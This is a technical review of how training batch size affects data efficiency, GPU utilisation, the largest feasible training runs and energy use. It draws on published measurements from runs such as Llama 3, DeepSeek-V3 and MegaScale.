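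Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, trained a small model on satellite photographs to a fixed loss, using four batch sizes from 128 to 512 images on a single server with eight H100s. They found little or no gain in training efficiency from the larger batches. Most runs took a similar number of steps, so the largest batch used up to four times as many images as the smallest. However, the team kept the same learning rate for every batch size, and a higher rate might have let the larger batches finish in fewer steps. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk of enlarging a batch without retuning than of the batch size at which the hardware is fully used.

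### The case for small batches

A larger batch that doesn't raise throughput only increases the number of tokens a run needs. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend the smallest batch that gives full throughput and advise most developers against gradient accumulation.

The advice depends on small batches training well, which many developers doubt. The group trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, with batches ranging from one 512-token sequence to 4,096 sequences (2.1 million tokens). For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate and the coefficients of the optimiser's running averages together. All four optimisers they tested, including Adam and Muon, reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size. Even gradient descent without momentum was competitive at that size, and the gap between optimisers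 widened as the batch grew.

Small batches were also easier to tune. With one sequence per batch, Adam came close to its best loss across the whole range of settings tested, while at large batch sizes the loss rose sharply when a setting was poorly chosen. The researchers suggest this is because a large batch needs large steps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss surface far away.

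The researchers did have to adjust Adam by raising β₂ as the batch shrank, so that the average of squared gradients still covered the same number of tokens. For example, a value of 0.95 with 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 with one. When they applied this rule to an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, the small batches caught up. This result supports Bergsma and colleagues' suspicion that Adam's averages were one reason their smallest batches did worse than the trade-off curve predicts.

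The evidence from larger models is weaker. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Adam with one sequence per batch beat AdamW with 512 sequences, but the AdamW run used the original GPT-3 settings without tuning. With a tuned learning rate, the two did equally well on a 124-million-parameter model. The larger tests therefore suggest that very small batches need not harm training, but don't establish that they improve it.

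To use hardware efficiently, Marek and colleagues suggest at least several hundred tokens per device. A single device may then need a batch of only a few thousand tokens, whereas a large cluster may need many millions. They advise against gradient accumulation except when training with several replicas whose network connection is the bottleneck.

A batch of several hundred tokens is enough to keep memory traffic from slowing the matrix multiplications, but other overheads can raise the best batch size. H100s that rely on data parallelism across servers need about 2,500 tokens each to hide the gradient exchange behind computation. The optimiser step also adds memory traffic. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit running averages, AdamW reads and writes about 22 bytes per parameter at every update. On an H100 at its peak rates, this takes about a quarter as long as the arithmetic for a batch of 4,096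 tokens, but less than 2% as long as for 65,536. Gradient accumulation would recover some of this time even on a single GPU, though it has to read and write the stored gradients on every pass.

Small batches have a clearer advantage when memory is scarce. Without gradient accumulation, the software can update each weight as soon as its gradient is ready and discard the gradient. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model fit on a 40-gigabyte A100 in 16-bit precision, but the GPU has no room left for accumulated gradients or Adam's running averages. A small batch with a simpler optimiser makes it possible to train such a model on one GPU.

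### Microbatches on real clusters

Larger microbatches can also lower throughput. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this on clusters of 32 to 64 GPUs. They kept the whole batch at 128 sequences, so increasing the microbatch from one sequence to four also cut the number of microbatches to a quarter. The table shows their results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 32 NVIDIA H200s, next to the idle share calculated from the bubble formula for a simple schedule.

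| Division of the model | Predicted idle share, microbatch of 1 | Predicted idle share, microbatch of 4 | Measured effect of the larger microbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-way tensor parallelism, 4-way FSDP | 0% | 0% | Steps more than 3 times faster |
| 8-way tensor parallelism, 4 pipeline stages | 2% | 9% | Better performance |
| 2-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages | 10% | 32% | Sharp drop in efficiency |

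The threefold gain came in a setup that depended heavily on a slow network. Go and colleagues attribute the gain to larger messages, which use the available bandwidth better. Fewer passes probably helped too. Each of the four FSDP groups processed 32 sequences, in 32 passes with the small microbatch and 8 with the large one, so the GPUs could gather the weights a quarter as often. The setup also started out slower than the pipelined ones, which left more room for improvement.

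With 16 stages, the larger microbatch left 32 microbatches instead of 128. If each token took the same time to process as before, the bigger bubble alone would lower throughput by about a quarter. Go and colleagues also blame GPUs that slowed as they heated up and competition for network bandwidth. The bubble formula doesn't account for either, but it predicts that the setup with 16 stages would lose far more throughput than the one with four.

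These experiments show that, with a fixed total batch, filling each chip conflicts with filling the pipeline, and that the best compromise depends on how engineers have split the model. They don't show that a larger total batch lowers utilisation. With a batch of 512 sequences, there would still have been 128 microbatches, each of four sequences, and the predicted idle share would have stayed at 10%.

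The effect of microbatch size also depends on the chip. When the group trained models of about 30 billion parameters on AMD's MI250, larger microbatches generally improved efficiency, and the chips ran out of memory before heat became a problem.

### Reinforcement learning on fixed hardware

When the number of chips is fixed, reinforcement learning leaves more room to improve utilisation than pretraining does. In this later phase of training, a language model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each update therefore requires generating text as well as learning from it.

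A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each token. When few answers are in progress, the chip does little arithmetic per byte it reads and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Generating more answers at once lets the chip use each read for all of them, so it does more arithmetic per byte. Training, by contrast, processes all the tokens of the finished answers together, so it usually saturates the chip already.

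Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how batch size affects generation and training for a dense model with 110 billion parameters. Generating 32 answers at once instead of one makes each token step take 2.3 times as long, so total throughput rises almost 14-fold. Training on 32 sequences instead of one takes 32 times as long, so throughput does not rise. Larger batches stop improving generation throughput when arithmetic becomes the limit, or when the stored intermediate results of all the unfinished answers take up too much memory or bandwidth.

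The group, at the Chinese company Tencent, then measured both tasks on fixed sets of accelerators, using mixture-of-experts models with about 3 billion active parameters. One experiment used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a second model to estimate how good an answer will be. Collecting 256 answers took 39 seconds and collecting 1,024 took 68, so quadrupling the batch raised generation throughput 2.29-fold. That figure excludes the training part of each update.

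The other experiment used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem. Quadrupling the batch raised generation throughput only 1.36-fold. Training throughput did not improve, because doubling the batch slightly more than doubled the time for an update, from 101 to 209 seconds.

For GRPO, the group also measured the time to reach a score of 77% on competition mathematics. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table gives batch size in answers, not tokens, because answers vary in length.

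| Answers per update | Answers needed | Relative throughput | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 102,000 | 0.73 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 123,000 | 1.00 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 123,000 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 123,000 | 1.36 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 123,000 | 1.41 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 197,000 | 1.30 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 197,000 | 1.36 | 14.0 |

Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192 answers cut training time by 29% on the same hardware. Most of that gain came from the first doubling. Beyond 8,192, the model needed 60% more answers and throughput stopped improving, so training took longer than with the original batch size.

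A larger batch shortens training only if it raises throughput by a larger factor than it raises the amount of data needed to reach the target. Whether it does depends as much on the learning rate as on the hardware. When the group doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers but left the learning rate unchanged, throughput rose by 17% and the model needed 67% more answers. That run took 16.9 hours, longer than any in the table.

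The exact size of the penalty at the largest batches is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested each model only at intervals. The run with 16,384 answers per update had already reached 79.6% at the checkpoint used for the comparison, so it may have passed 77% some time before. Even so, they measured lower throughput at both of the largest batch sizes than at 8,192, so those runs could have reached 77% first only by learning from fewer answers than the 8,192 run needed.

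## Batch size and utilisation in the largest training runs

As training runs grow, engineers spread each step over more chips, until each chip has too little work to stay busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a run can become before that happens. In their model, this limit grows with the square of the batch size, so it depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size rises. Developers have increased batch sizes from 3 million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than 90 million.

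### How batch size limits a run

The model describes a compute-optimal run of fixed length, normally three months. It reduces a transformer with N parameters to L blocks of two weight matrices each. Engineers can divide the work in three ways:

- Each block gets its own pipeline stage, which makes L stages.
- Several chips share the matrices of one block. If a chip needs a piece of at least w × w numbers to work efficiently, N/(2Lw²) chips can share a stage.
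- Several replicas share the batch. A pipeline without bubbles needs about 2L microbatches per replica. If each chip needs at least q tokens at a time, a batch of B tokens is enough for B/(2Lq) replicas.

Multiplying the three gives the largest number of chips that can work efficiently:

n = B × N / (4L × w² × q)

Running at F FLOP/s for a time t, these chips perform n × F × t operations. A compute-optimal dense model trains on 20N tokens and so needs 120N² operations. Setting the two equal gives the largest model, and from it the largest amount of computation, C:

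N = (B/L) × F × t / (480 × w² × q)

C = (1/1920) × (B/L)² × (F × t / (w² × q))²

The square arises because a larger batch raises the number of usable chips in two ways. Doubling B doubles the number of chips that can train a given model. The extra computation then allows a model twice as large, trained on twice the data, and its larger matrices double the number of usable chips again. Adding layers has the opposite effect, because a longer pipeline needs more microbatches per replica, so the same batch supports fewer replicas.

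The smallest efficient piece of work depends on the hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one chip, because the network between servers is the tightest bottleneck. Splitting a matrix creates network traffic proportional to wq, while the arithmetic is proportional to w²q, so w must be at least 26,400. Each microbatch must also read and write a gradient for every weight, which takes too long unless q is at least 591 tokens. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and three months, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. That is roughly 500 times the computation that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports for Llama 3 405B, the largest model Meta described there.

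By these formulas, the run would train a 13-trillion-parameter model on 250 trillion tokens, using about 2.4 million H100s. It would take 63 million steps of an eighth of a second each, whereas each training step of Llama 3 405B took about six seconds on 16,384 GPUs.

A fuller simulation, which also models the chip's memory and the best way to divide the work, gives nearly the same result. The limit here is the training scale at which MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, that is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones. If the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate the researchers cited in 2024, they would reach this scale in about 2027.

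Beyond that point, engineers can still add servers and accept lower utilisation, but only up to a limit set by latency. Starting a matrix multiplication and exchanging the result takes about 9 microseconds, however small the multiplication is. A forward and backward pass through 100 blocks contains 400 multiplications that must run in sequence, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore have at most about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the largest compute-optimal run that could finish in that time is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, regardless of the number of chips.

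The researchers stress that these limits could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The first formula depends on the fourth power of the side length w, and they estimate that the fastest network NVIDIA already sells would raise the limit it gives to about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The model also leaves out hardware failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 2.4 million GPUs would stop about every 75 seconds, so it would have to replace failed chips without halting the run.

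### Why the growth of the batch matters

The limit should change little as batches grow beyond 4 million tokens, because larger models also have more layers and the limit depends on batch size B and layer count L only through the ratio B/L. From the models in an earlier scaling study, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer that the number of layers grows as N^0.27, or about C^0.135. Their baseline batch size grows as C^(1/6), so the ratio hardly changes. The exponent of 1/6 follows from their conjecture that the noise scale is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which falls roughly as C^(−1/6) in compute-optimal training.

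If the batch grows faster than the number of layers, each increase in the size of a run also raises the limit. Let K be the limit for a constant ratio, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, and let C₀ be a reference run of 3 × 10²³ FLOPs with a 4-million-token batch and 100 blocks. If B/L grows as C^α, the formula in their appendix on robustness simplifies to

limit = C₀ × (K/C₀)^(1/(1 − 2α))

The table applies it to four growth rates. The third comes from the laws based on data size (D), in which the critical batch size grows roughly as D^0.47. In compute-optimal training, data size grows as the square root of compute (C), so the critical batch size grows as about C^0.23.

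| Growth of the batch size | Batch size at the limit (tokens) | Largest run at good utilisation (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| C^(1/6), the baseline | 29 million | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| C^0.23, from the data-based laws | 94 million | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| C^0.327, from DeepSeek's 2024 fit | 1.5 billion | 2 × 10³¹ |

Doubling the exponent from 1/6 to about 1/3 raises the limit by almost three orders of magnitude. With DeepSeek's exponent, the latency limit rises to as much as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOPs, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this exponent rather optimistic. DeepSeek fitted it to the optimal batch size, not the critical one, and trained many of its models on more data than is compute-optimal. Money would run out before training reached this limit, since even a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would cost over a trillion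 dollars at 2024 rental prices.

The limits depend on the starting critical batch size as well as its growth rate. The reference run trains on about 1 trillion tokens, for which the data-based laws give a critical batch size of 7.7 million tokens at the 20% threshold and 34 million at the twofold threshold. Starting from these values instead of 4 million raises the limit in the third row to about 10³⁰ and 5 × 10³¹ FLOPs respectively, although half of the computation at the twofold threshold would only make up for the wasted data. DeepSeek's law gives 14 million tokens for the reference run, and starting there raises the last limit to about 10³³ FLOPs. This is close to the full simulation's 3 × 10³³, so a different starting point may explain why the simulation shows a larger effect than the appendix.

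If the critical batch size plateaus at 17 million tokens, as it seemed to in the OLMo measurements, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. This is at least fifty times lower than the limit the square-root laws imply with their own starting points.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula divides the limit by the sparsity, the ratio of all experts to active ones. The simulation assumes that the batch size can grow with the square root of sparsity, which would cancel this reduction. Tian and colleagues found that the optimal batch size was only a third larger with 1/32 of the experts active, while square-root growth would make it almost six times larger. If the critical batch size behaves the same way, the limit for models this sparse is about 18 times lower than the simulation assumes.

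### Batches in published training runs

Li and colleagues collected the batch schedules of recent language models from their technical reports. The table adds data from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the OLMo run discussed earlier. The last two columns apply the dense-model laws of Zhang and colleagues (20% threshold) and Bergsma and colleagues (twofold threshold) to each model's training token count.

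| Model | Training tokens | Batch size (tokens) | When it grew | 20% threshold | Twofold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.3 trillion | 32,000 → 3.2 million | First 4–12 billion tokens | 4.4 million | 19 million |
| Gopher 280B | 0.3 trillion | 3 → 6 million | Halfway | 4.4 million | 19 million |
| GLM-130B | 0.4 trillion | 0.4 → 8.7 million | First 2.5% | 5.1 million | 22 million |
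| PaLM 540B | 0.8 trillion | 1 → 2.1 → 4.2 million | At 7% and 24% | 6.9 million | 30 million |
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 → 3 million | Halfway | 9.1 million | 39 million |
| OLMo 1B | 4 trillion | 2.1 million | Constant | 15 million | 64 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 15 trillion | 4 → 8 → 16 million | At 252 million and 2.87 trillion tokens | 28 million | 118 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 13 → 63 million | First 469 billion tokens | 28 million | 117 million |
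| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | Constant | 28 million | 120 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | Small → 75.5 million | Early in the run | 40 million | 167 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | Small → 94.4 million | Early in the run | 40 million | 170 million |

None of these batches reaches the twofold threshold. Most of the dense models' batches are also below the 20% threshold, but those of the four most recent mixture-of-experts models (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the two V4 models) are about twice that threshold.

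Taken literally, the Power Lines law of Bergsma and colleagues means that these four models used data inefficiently. At its final batch size, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed 68% more tokens than the minimum for its loss, compared with about 15% for Llama 3 405B. With very small batches, DeepSeek-V3 could have reached the same loss on 8.8 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. A developer with plenty of data and a deadline might accept this inefficiency to finish training sooner.

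But that law comes from dense models trained with AdamW on at most about a hundredth as much data. Tian and colleagues fitted a law to mixture-of-experts models. For DeepSeek-V3's budget with 1/32 of the experts active, it gives an optimal batch size of about 58 million tokens, close to the 63 million that DeepSeek used. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro model uses 6 of 384 experts for each token, for which the law gives 92 million tokens, against an actual 94.4 million. For the Flash model, which uses 6 of 256, it gives 88 million, against an actual 75.5 million. If this law is right, the large batches waste almost nothing. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because Tian and colleagues tested the law on only 159 billion tokens and used Muon, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW.

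NVIDIA's Muon experiments offer some support for the second reading. For their mixture-of-experts model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the Power Lines law gives a critical batch size of 56 million tokens, yet Muon with a batch of 75 million did about as well as AdamW with 25 million. But Muon's greater efficiency could have hidden some waste from the larger batch. Testing either law at this scale would require training the same model with the same optimiser at several batch sizes.

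DeepSeek also used batches two to nearly three times as large as its own 2024 formula gives. Applied to the active parameters, the formula gives 30 million tokens for V3, 28 million for V4-Flash and 44 million for V4-Pro. Hardware may have influenced such choices, since Lau and colleagues conclude from their review of open models that developers set batch sizes mostly by the hardware they have. They name Stable LM 2 1.6B as an exception because its developers explicitly weighed training time against the extra tokens.

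Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline batch sizes are also smaller than the ones developers now use. Their formula gives 9 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, 27 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 43 million for V4-Pro, each about half the actual batch size. If the larger batches waste little data, the limit on efficient runs is about four times higher than in the baseline.

### What the batch ramps achieve

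Most of the ramps are short. DeepSeek-V3 reached its full batch size after 469 billion tokens, 3% of its total, and Nemotron-4, an NVIDIA model that Lau and colleagues describe, tripled its batch size within the first 5%. A ramp this short can't save much data, because nearly all of the data is processed afterwards at a fixed batch size. If DeepSeek raised the batch size evenly during the ramp, the ramp added about 3% to the number of steps.

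Meta started with small batches for a different reason. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, they made training more stable, and the later increases made it more efficient. The run had few loss spikes and needed no intervention to correct divergence. Meta doesn't compare it with a run at a constant batch size, so the effect of increasing the batch size gradually is unknown. If the reported length of the first stage, 252 million tokens, is right, that stage can hardly have mattered, because it lasted only about 60 steps, while the learning-rate warmup lasted 8,000. The second increase came after almost a fifth of the data.

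Batch sizes in these runs also increase faster than the OLMo measurements would justify. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the critical batch size reached about 17 million tokens after 503 billion tokens of training. By the same point in its training, DeepSeek-V3 was using batches of 63 million tokens. Either the critical batch size was much higher for DeepSeek's model, or its large batches wasted data at this stage in exchange for fewer steps.

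### Sharing one batch among more GPUs

The most useful published measurements of utilisation come from tests that vary the number of GPUs while keeping the model, software and batch size fixed. Meta ran such a test while training Llama 3 405B. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes a similar test at ByteDance, using a 175-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's older Ampere GPUs.

| Model | Batch size (tokens) | GPUs | Tokens per GPU | MFU |
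|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16.8 million | 8,192 | 2,048 | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16.8 million | 16,384 | 1,024 | 41% |
| MegaScale 175B | 12.6 million | 3,072 | 4,096 | 59.1% |
| MegaScale 175B | 12.6 million | 6,144 | 2,048 | 57.3% |
| MegaScale 175B | 12.6 million | 8,192 | 1,536 | 54.9% |
| MegaScale 175B | 12.6 million | 12,288 | 1,024 | 55.2% |
| MegaScale 175B | 1.6 million | 768 | 2,048 | 61.3% |
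| MegaScale 175B | 1.6 million | 1,024 | 1,536 | 59.0% |

Doubling the number of GPUs lowered Llama 3's MFU by two percentage points. Meta attributes the drop to each replica receiving 16 sequences per batch instead of 32. By the bubble formula, with 16 pipeline stages, one sequence per microbatch and eight groups of layers per stage (the most that 126 layers allow), this change raises the idle share of GPU time from 5.5% to 10.5%. That increase would be enough on its own to lower MFU from 43% to about 41%.

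Meta could have kept 32 sequences per replica by doubling the batch to 33.5 million tokens. Judging by the reported FLOP/s, this would have raised throughput by at most 8%. Under the Power Lines law, the run would then have needed 13% more tokens, so it would have finished later. Enlarging a batch can thus lengthen training even when the batch is far below the critical size, if the chips are already fairly busy.

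In both tests, utilisation fell only slightly when many GPUs shared a large batch. ByteDance's run became 3.7 times as fast with four times as many GPUs, so it used only 7% more GPU-hours. These runs process 1,024 tokens per GPU, well below the roughly 2,500 that an H100 needs under pure data parallelism. But 128 GPUs share each replica of Llama 3 and divide its gradients, so the relevant figure for the gradient exchange is the number of tokens per replica, about 131,000.

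In the MegaScale figures, MFU also drops when the batch size rises along with the number of GPUs. Going from 1,024 GPUs and 1.6 million tokens to 8,192 GPUs and 12.6 million leaves every GPU and every replica with the same amount of work, but MFU falls from 59.0% to 54.9%. It drops by the same four points in the pair with 2,048 tokens per GPU. The pipeline bubble can't explain the drop, because each replica has the same number of microbatches. Larger clusters probably lose this time to communication and to waiting for their slowest members. However, Jiang and colleagues report almost no loss of MFU for a 530-billion-parameter model when they raised the batch size in proportion to the number of GPUs.

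### A larger batch to shrink the pipeline bubble

ByteDance also tripled the batch from 0.5 million to 1.6 million tokens while keeping the number of GPUs fixed at 256. This raised MFU from 62.3% to 65.3%, a 4.8% gain in throughput. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the pipeline filling and draining less often when there are fewer, larger steps.

The microbatch size determines whether the pipeline bubble accounts for all of the throughput gain from tripling the batch. The model has eight pipeline stages with six groups of layers each. With one sequence per microbatch, the pipeline would have been idle less than 2% of the time before the increase, and tripling the batch would raise throughput by only 1.2%. With four sequences, the predicted gain is 4.7%, almost exactly the measured gain. If the microbatches held fewer than four sequences, the rest of the gain probably came from exchanging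 gradients and updating the parameters less often.

The paper overstates the general benefit when it says that a fourfold larger batch removes 87.5% of the pipeline bubbles. Filling and draining the pipeline takes the same time per step whatever the batch size, so replacing four steps with one removes 75%.

The team switched from Adam to LAMB to keep the larger batch from harming the model. In their test on a 13-billion-parameter model, LAMB with a fourfold batch reached the same loss as Adam after about 250 billion tokens. This supports using LAMB with a larger batch but doesn't show that LAMB was necessary, because the comparison didn't include Adam at the larger batch size. Well-tuned Adam had already matched or beaten LAMB at large batch sizes on BERT. The utilisation test also used a modest batch. For 300 billion tokens, the Power Lines law gives an optimal batch size of about 1.6 million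 tokens, so the tripled batch probably required no extra data.

### Comparing utilisation between runs

Differences between developers' systems are much larger than these effects of batch size. On 12,288 GPUs, with the same model and batch, MegaScale reached an MFU of 55.2%, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM, the open-source software that ByteDance started from. In the test on 256 GPUs, changes to the software and the model's architecture raised MFU by 14.6 percentage points before the larger batch added 3.0. Llama 3's throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

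MFU can be misleading when comparing runs on different hardware. At full scale, Llama 3 and MegaScale both gave each GPU 1,024 tokens per step, but MFU was 41% for Llama 3 and 55.2% for MegaScale. Yet each of Llama 3's newer GPUs did 2.3 times as much useful arithmetic per second. Their peak rate is so much higher that memory and network speeds keep them further below it.

The MFU of DeepSeek-V3's training run depends on which peak rate is used. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. With 37 billion active parameters, this works out at about 340 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, leaving out attention, for an MFU of 35% against the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision, which has twice the peak rate, so MFU could also be put at 17%.

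Both figures are lower than Llama 3's, although DeepSeek's batch was almost four times as large. The two runs also differ in architecture, precision and network, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger batch reduced utilisation, but it does show that a large batch is not enough to keep chips busy. Published reports can establish that a given batch size works in a long run, and what utilisation one system achieved with it. Estimating the effect of the batch itself requires a comparison like Meta's or ByteDance's, in which the rest of the system stays the same.

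## Whether larger batches cut training energy

A larger batch cuts training energy if it makes underused chips busier and the run needs little extra data. The largest measured saving is fourfold, for a small image model on a server that was badly underused with the smaller batch, but the reported results do not include accuracy. Large language-model runs keep their chips much busier, so a larger batch can probably cut their energy use by only a few per cent. A batch near the critical size probably uses more energy than a moderate one.

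### The energy of a run

Energy to target is the electricity a run uses to reach a stated loss or accuracy:

energy to target = tokens needed × energy per token

Adding chips to finish sooner changes neither the energy used per token nor the number of tokens needed. A larger batch lowers the energy per token only if chips spend less time drawing power while they wait, or if the fixed work of each step, such as the optimiser update, covers more tokens. Busier chips draw more power, which offsets part of the saving, and a batch above the optimal size needs more tokens.

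The energy saved by reducing waiting depends on how much power a waiting GPU draws. In *Kareus*, Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) divide a GPU's energy into a static part, which it uses whenever it is switched on and ready, and a dynamic part for computation and memory traffic. They trained Qwen 3 1.7B, a small language model, on 16 A100s. Each step took 5.60 seconds and used 26,745 joules, of which 20% was static. Each GPU therefore drew an average of 298 watts, including 60 watts of static power. Overlapping communication with computation made the step 5% shorter but reduced its energy by only 0.8%, because the GPUs still did the same arithmetic and moved slightly more data to and from memory, so only the static part shrank.

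Waiting can waste far more energy than that. In the runs by Fernandez and colleagues, expanding the H100 cluster lowered throughput per GPU by 37% but power per GPU by only 6%. If power has a constant part and a part proportional to throughput, the constant part is about 555 of 658 watts. A GPU that waits for other GPUs usually has a communication kernel running, which probably explains why its power stays so high. On a cluster like this, removing the waiting would save energy almost in proportion to the time saved.

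Training on fewer tokens saves energy more reliably, because it reduces both static and dynamic energy. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) reports roughly constant power throughout each training run, and concludes that cutting training time cuts energy by the same percentage. This is true when a run stops earlier, but not when it does the same work with less waiting, as the Qwen example shows.

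### A simple model of the best batch size

The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. It takes the number of tokens from the trade-off curve and adds a fixed amount of energy for every step:

relative energy = (1 + B/Bcrit) × (1 + b₀/B)

Here b₀ is the batch size at which the fixed energy of a step equals the energy of processing its tokens. A relative energy of 1 would mean a run that needs only the minimum number of tokens and has no fixed costs. The energy is lowest at

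best batch size = √(b₀ × Bcrit)

where it equals (1 + √(b₀/Bcrit))². The table assumes that b₀ is 0.25 million tokens and Bcrit is 16 million.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed, relative to Dmin | Energy per token | Energy to target | Steps, relative to Smin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 1.02 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 65 |
| 0.5 million | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 33 |
| 2 million | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 9 |
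| 8 million | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 16 million | 2.00 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 2 |

Raising the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens cuts training energy by 18%, but raising it further to 8 million cancels the saving. Training at the critical batch size takes 78% fewer steps than training at the most energy-efficient size, but uses 60% more energy. A batch half or twice the most energy-efficient size uses only 5% more energy.

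*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's formula for the critical batch size, defines the minimum compute for a given loss as the compute needed to reach it at a batch size far below the critical one. The batch size that uses the least energy is larger than the one that needs the least computation because of fixed energy overheads.

The trade-off curve fails at very small batch sizes, which changes the token term but not the general conclusion. A run needs the least data at the optimal batch size, so a small increase from there adds almost no tokens, while the energy per token is still falling. Training energy should therefore be lowest at a batch size somewhat above the optimal one.

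Every chip adds fixed overhead, so b₀ grows with the number of chips. Doubling the chips in the example raises b₀ to 0.5 million tokens, the best batch size to 2.8 million and the lowest possible energy by 9%. If a developer instead goes from the original best batch size to 16 million tokens and uses eight times as many chips, each drawing the same average power, the run finishes 4.5 times as fast but uses 78% more energy.

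Published throughput figures allow a rough estimate of b₀ for real systems. ByteDance gained 4.8% in throughput by tripling the batch to 1.6 million tokens on 256 GPUs, which implies a b₀ of about 39,000 tokens if time per token follows 1 + b₀/B. At the same b₀ per GPU, the 0.25 million assumed above would correspond to a cluster of about 1,650 GPUs. With a critical batch size of 16 million tokens, the batch that minimises energy to target on the 256 GPUs would be about 0.8 million, so tripling the batch would slightly increase that energy.

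For Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, doubling the batch could gain at most 8%, which puts b₀ at about 3 million tokens. With the Power Lines law's critical batch size of 118 million tokens, the best batch is then about 19 million tokens. This is close to the 16.8 million that Meta used, though the match could easily be a coincidence. If a waiting GPU draws only a fifth of its normal power, b₀ for energy is about 0.6 million tokens and the best batch for energy is about 8 million.

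By the same arithmetic, cutting steps may save little energy. Relative energy is also proportional to D + b₀ × S, and fewer steps reduce only the second term. If b₀ is 0.25 million tokens, the 43% cut in steps that Merrill and colleagues achieved over 658 billion tokens would save 2.4% of the energy on a fixed set of chips. The cut would save no energy if the developer added chips as the batch grew, so that each chip kept the same amount of work per step.

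### Measurements with a fixed amount of data

Most experiments on batch size and energy train for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, rather than to a fixed quality. The fourfold saving comes from one such experiment, reported in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). Both runs trained the image classifier ResNet-152 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, using a server with eight H100s.

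| | 512 images per batch | 4,096 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 26.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Average GPU utilisation | 36% | 77% |
| Median power of the server | 4.68 kW | 6.26 kW |
| Energy | 123 kWh | 30 kWh |

The server drew a third more power with the larger batch, but for only a fifth of the time. If its average power is split into a constant part and a part proportional to throughput, as for the H100 cluster, the constant part is about 4.3 kilowatts, compared with the 1.86 kilowatts the server drew when idle. The small-batch run therefore used most of its energy to keep the server running rather than to process images.

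Latif and colleagues used the same initial learning rate, 0.1, for both batch sizes. The larger-batch run made an eighth as many updates, and its rate would have been 0.8 under the linear scaling rule, so its model may well have been less accurate. But it would still have used less energy unless it needed more than about four times as many images to reach the same accuracy. The larger batch would probably save some energy at equal accuracy, but these two runs aren't enough to determine how much.

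*Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (2023) also reports that a larger batch raised power slightly and shortened training by much more. In *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), by contrast, an intermediate batch size used the least energy. A wattmeter recorded 391 watt-hours with a batch of 32, 280 with 64 and 320 with 128. The run with a batch of 32 took almost three times as long as the run with 128. Its GPU used less energy, but the rest of the computer drew power for longer.

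The comparison can depend on what a study counts as training energy. CodeCarbon, a software tool that estimates energy use, gave 252 watt-hours for the smallest batch and 246 for the largest, a difference of 2%, while the wattmeter showed a difference of 22%. A measurement that leaves out part of the computer's power draw will understate the energy saved by finishing sooner on the same machine.

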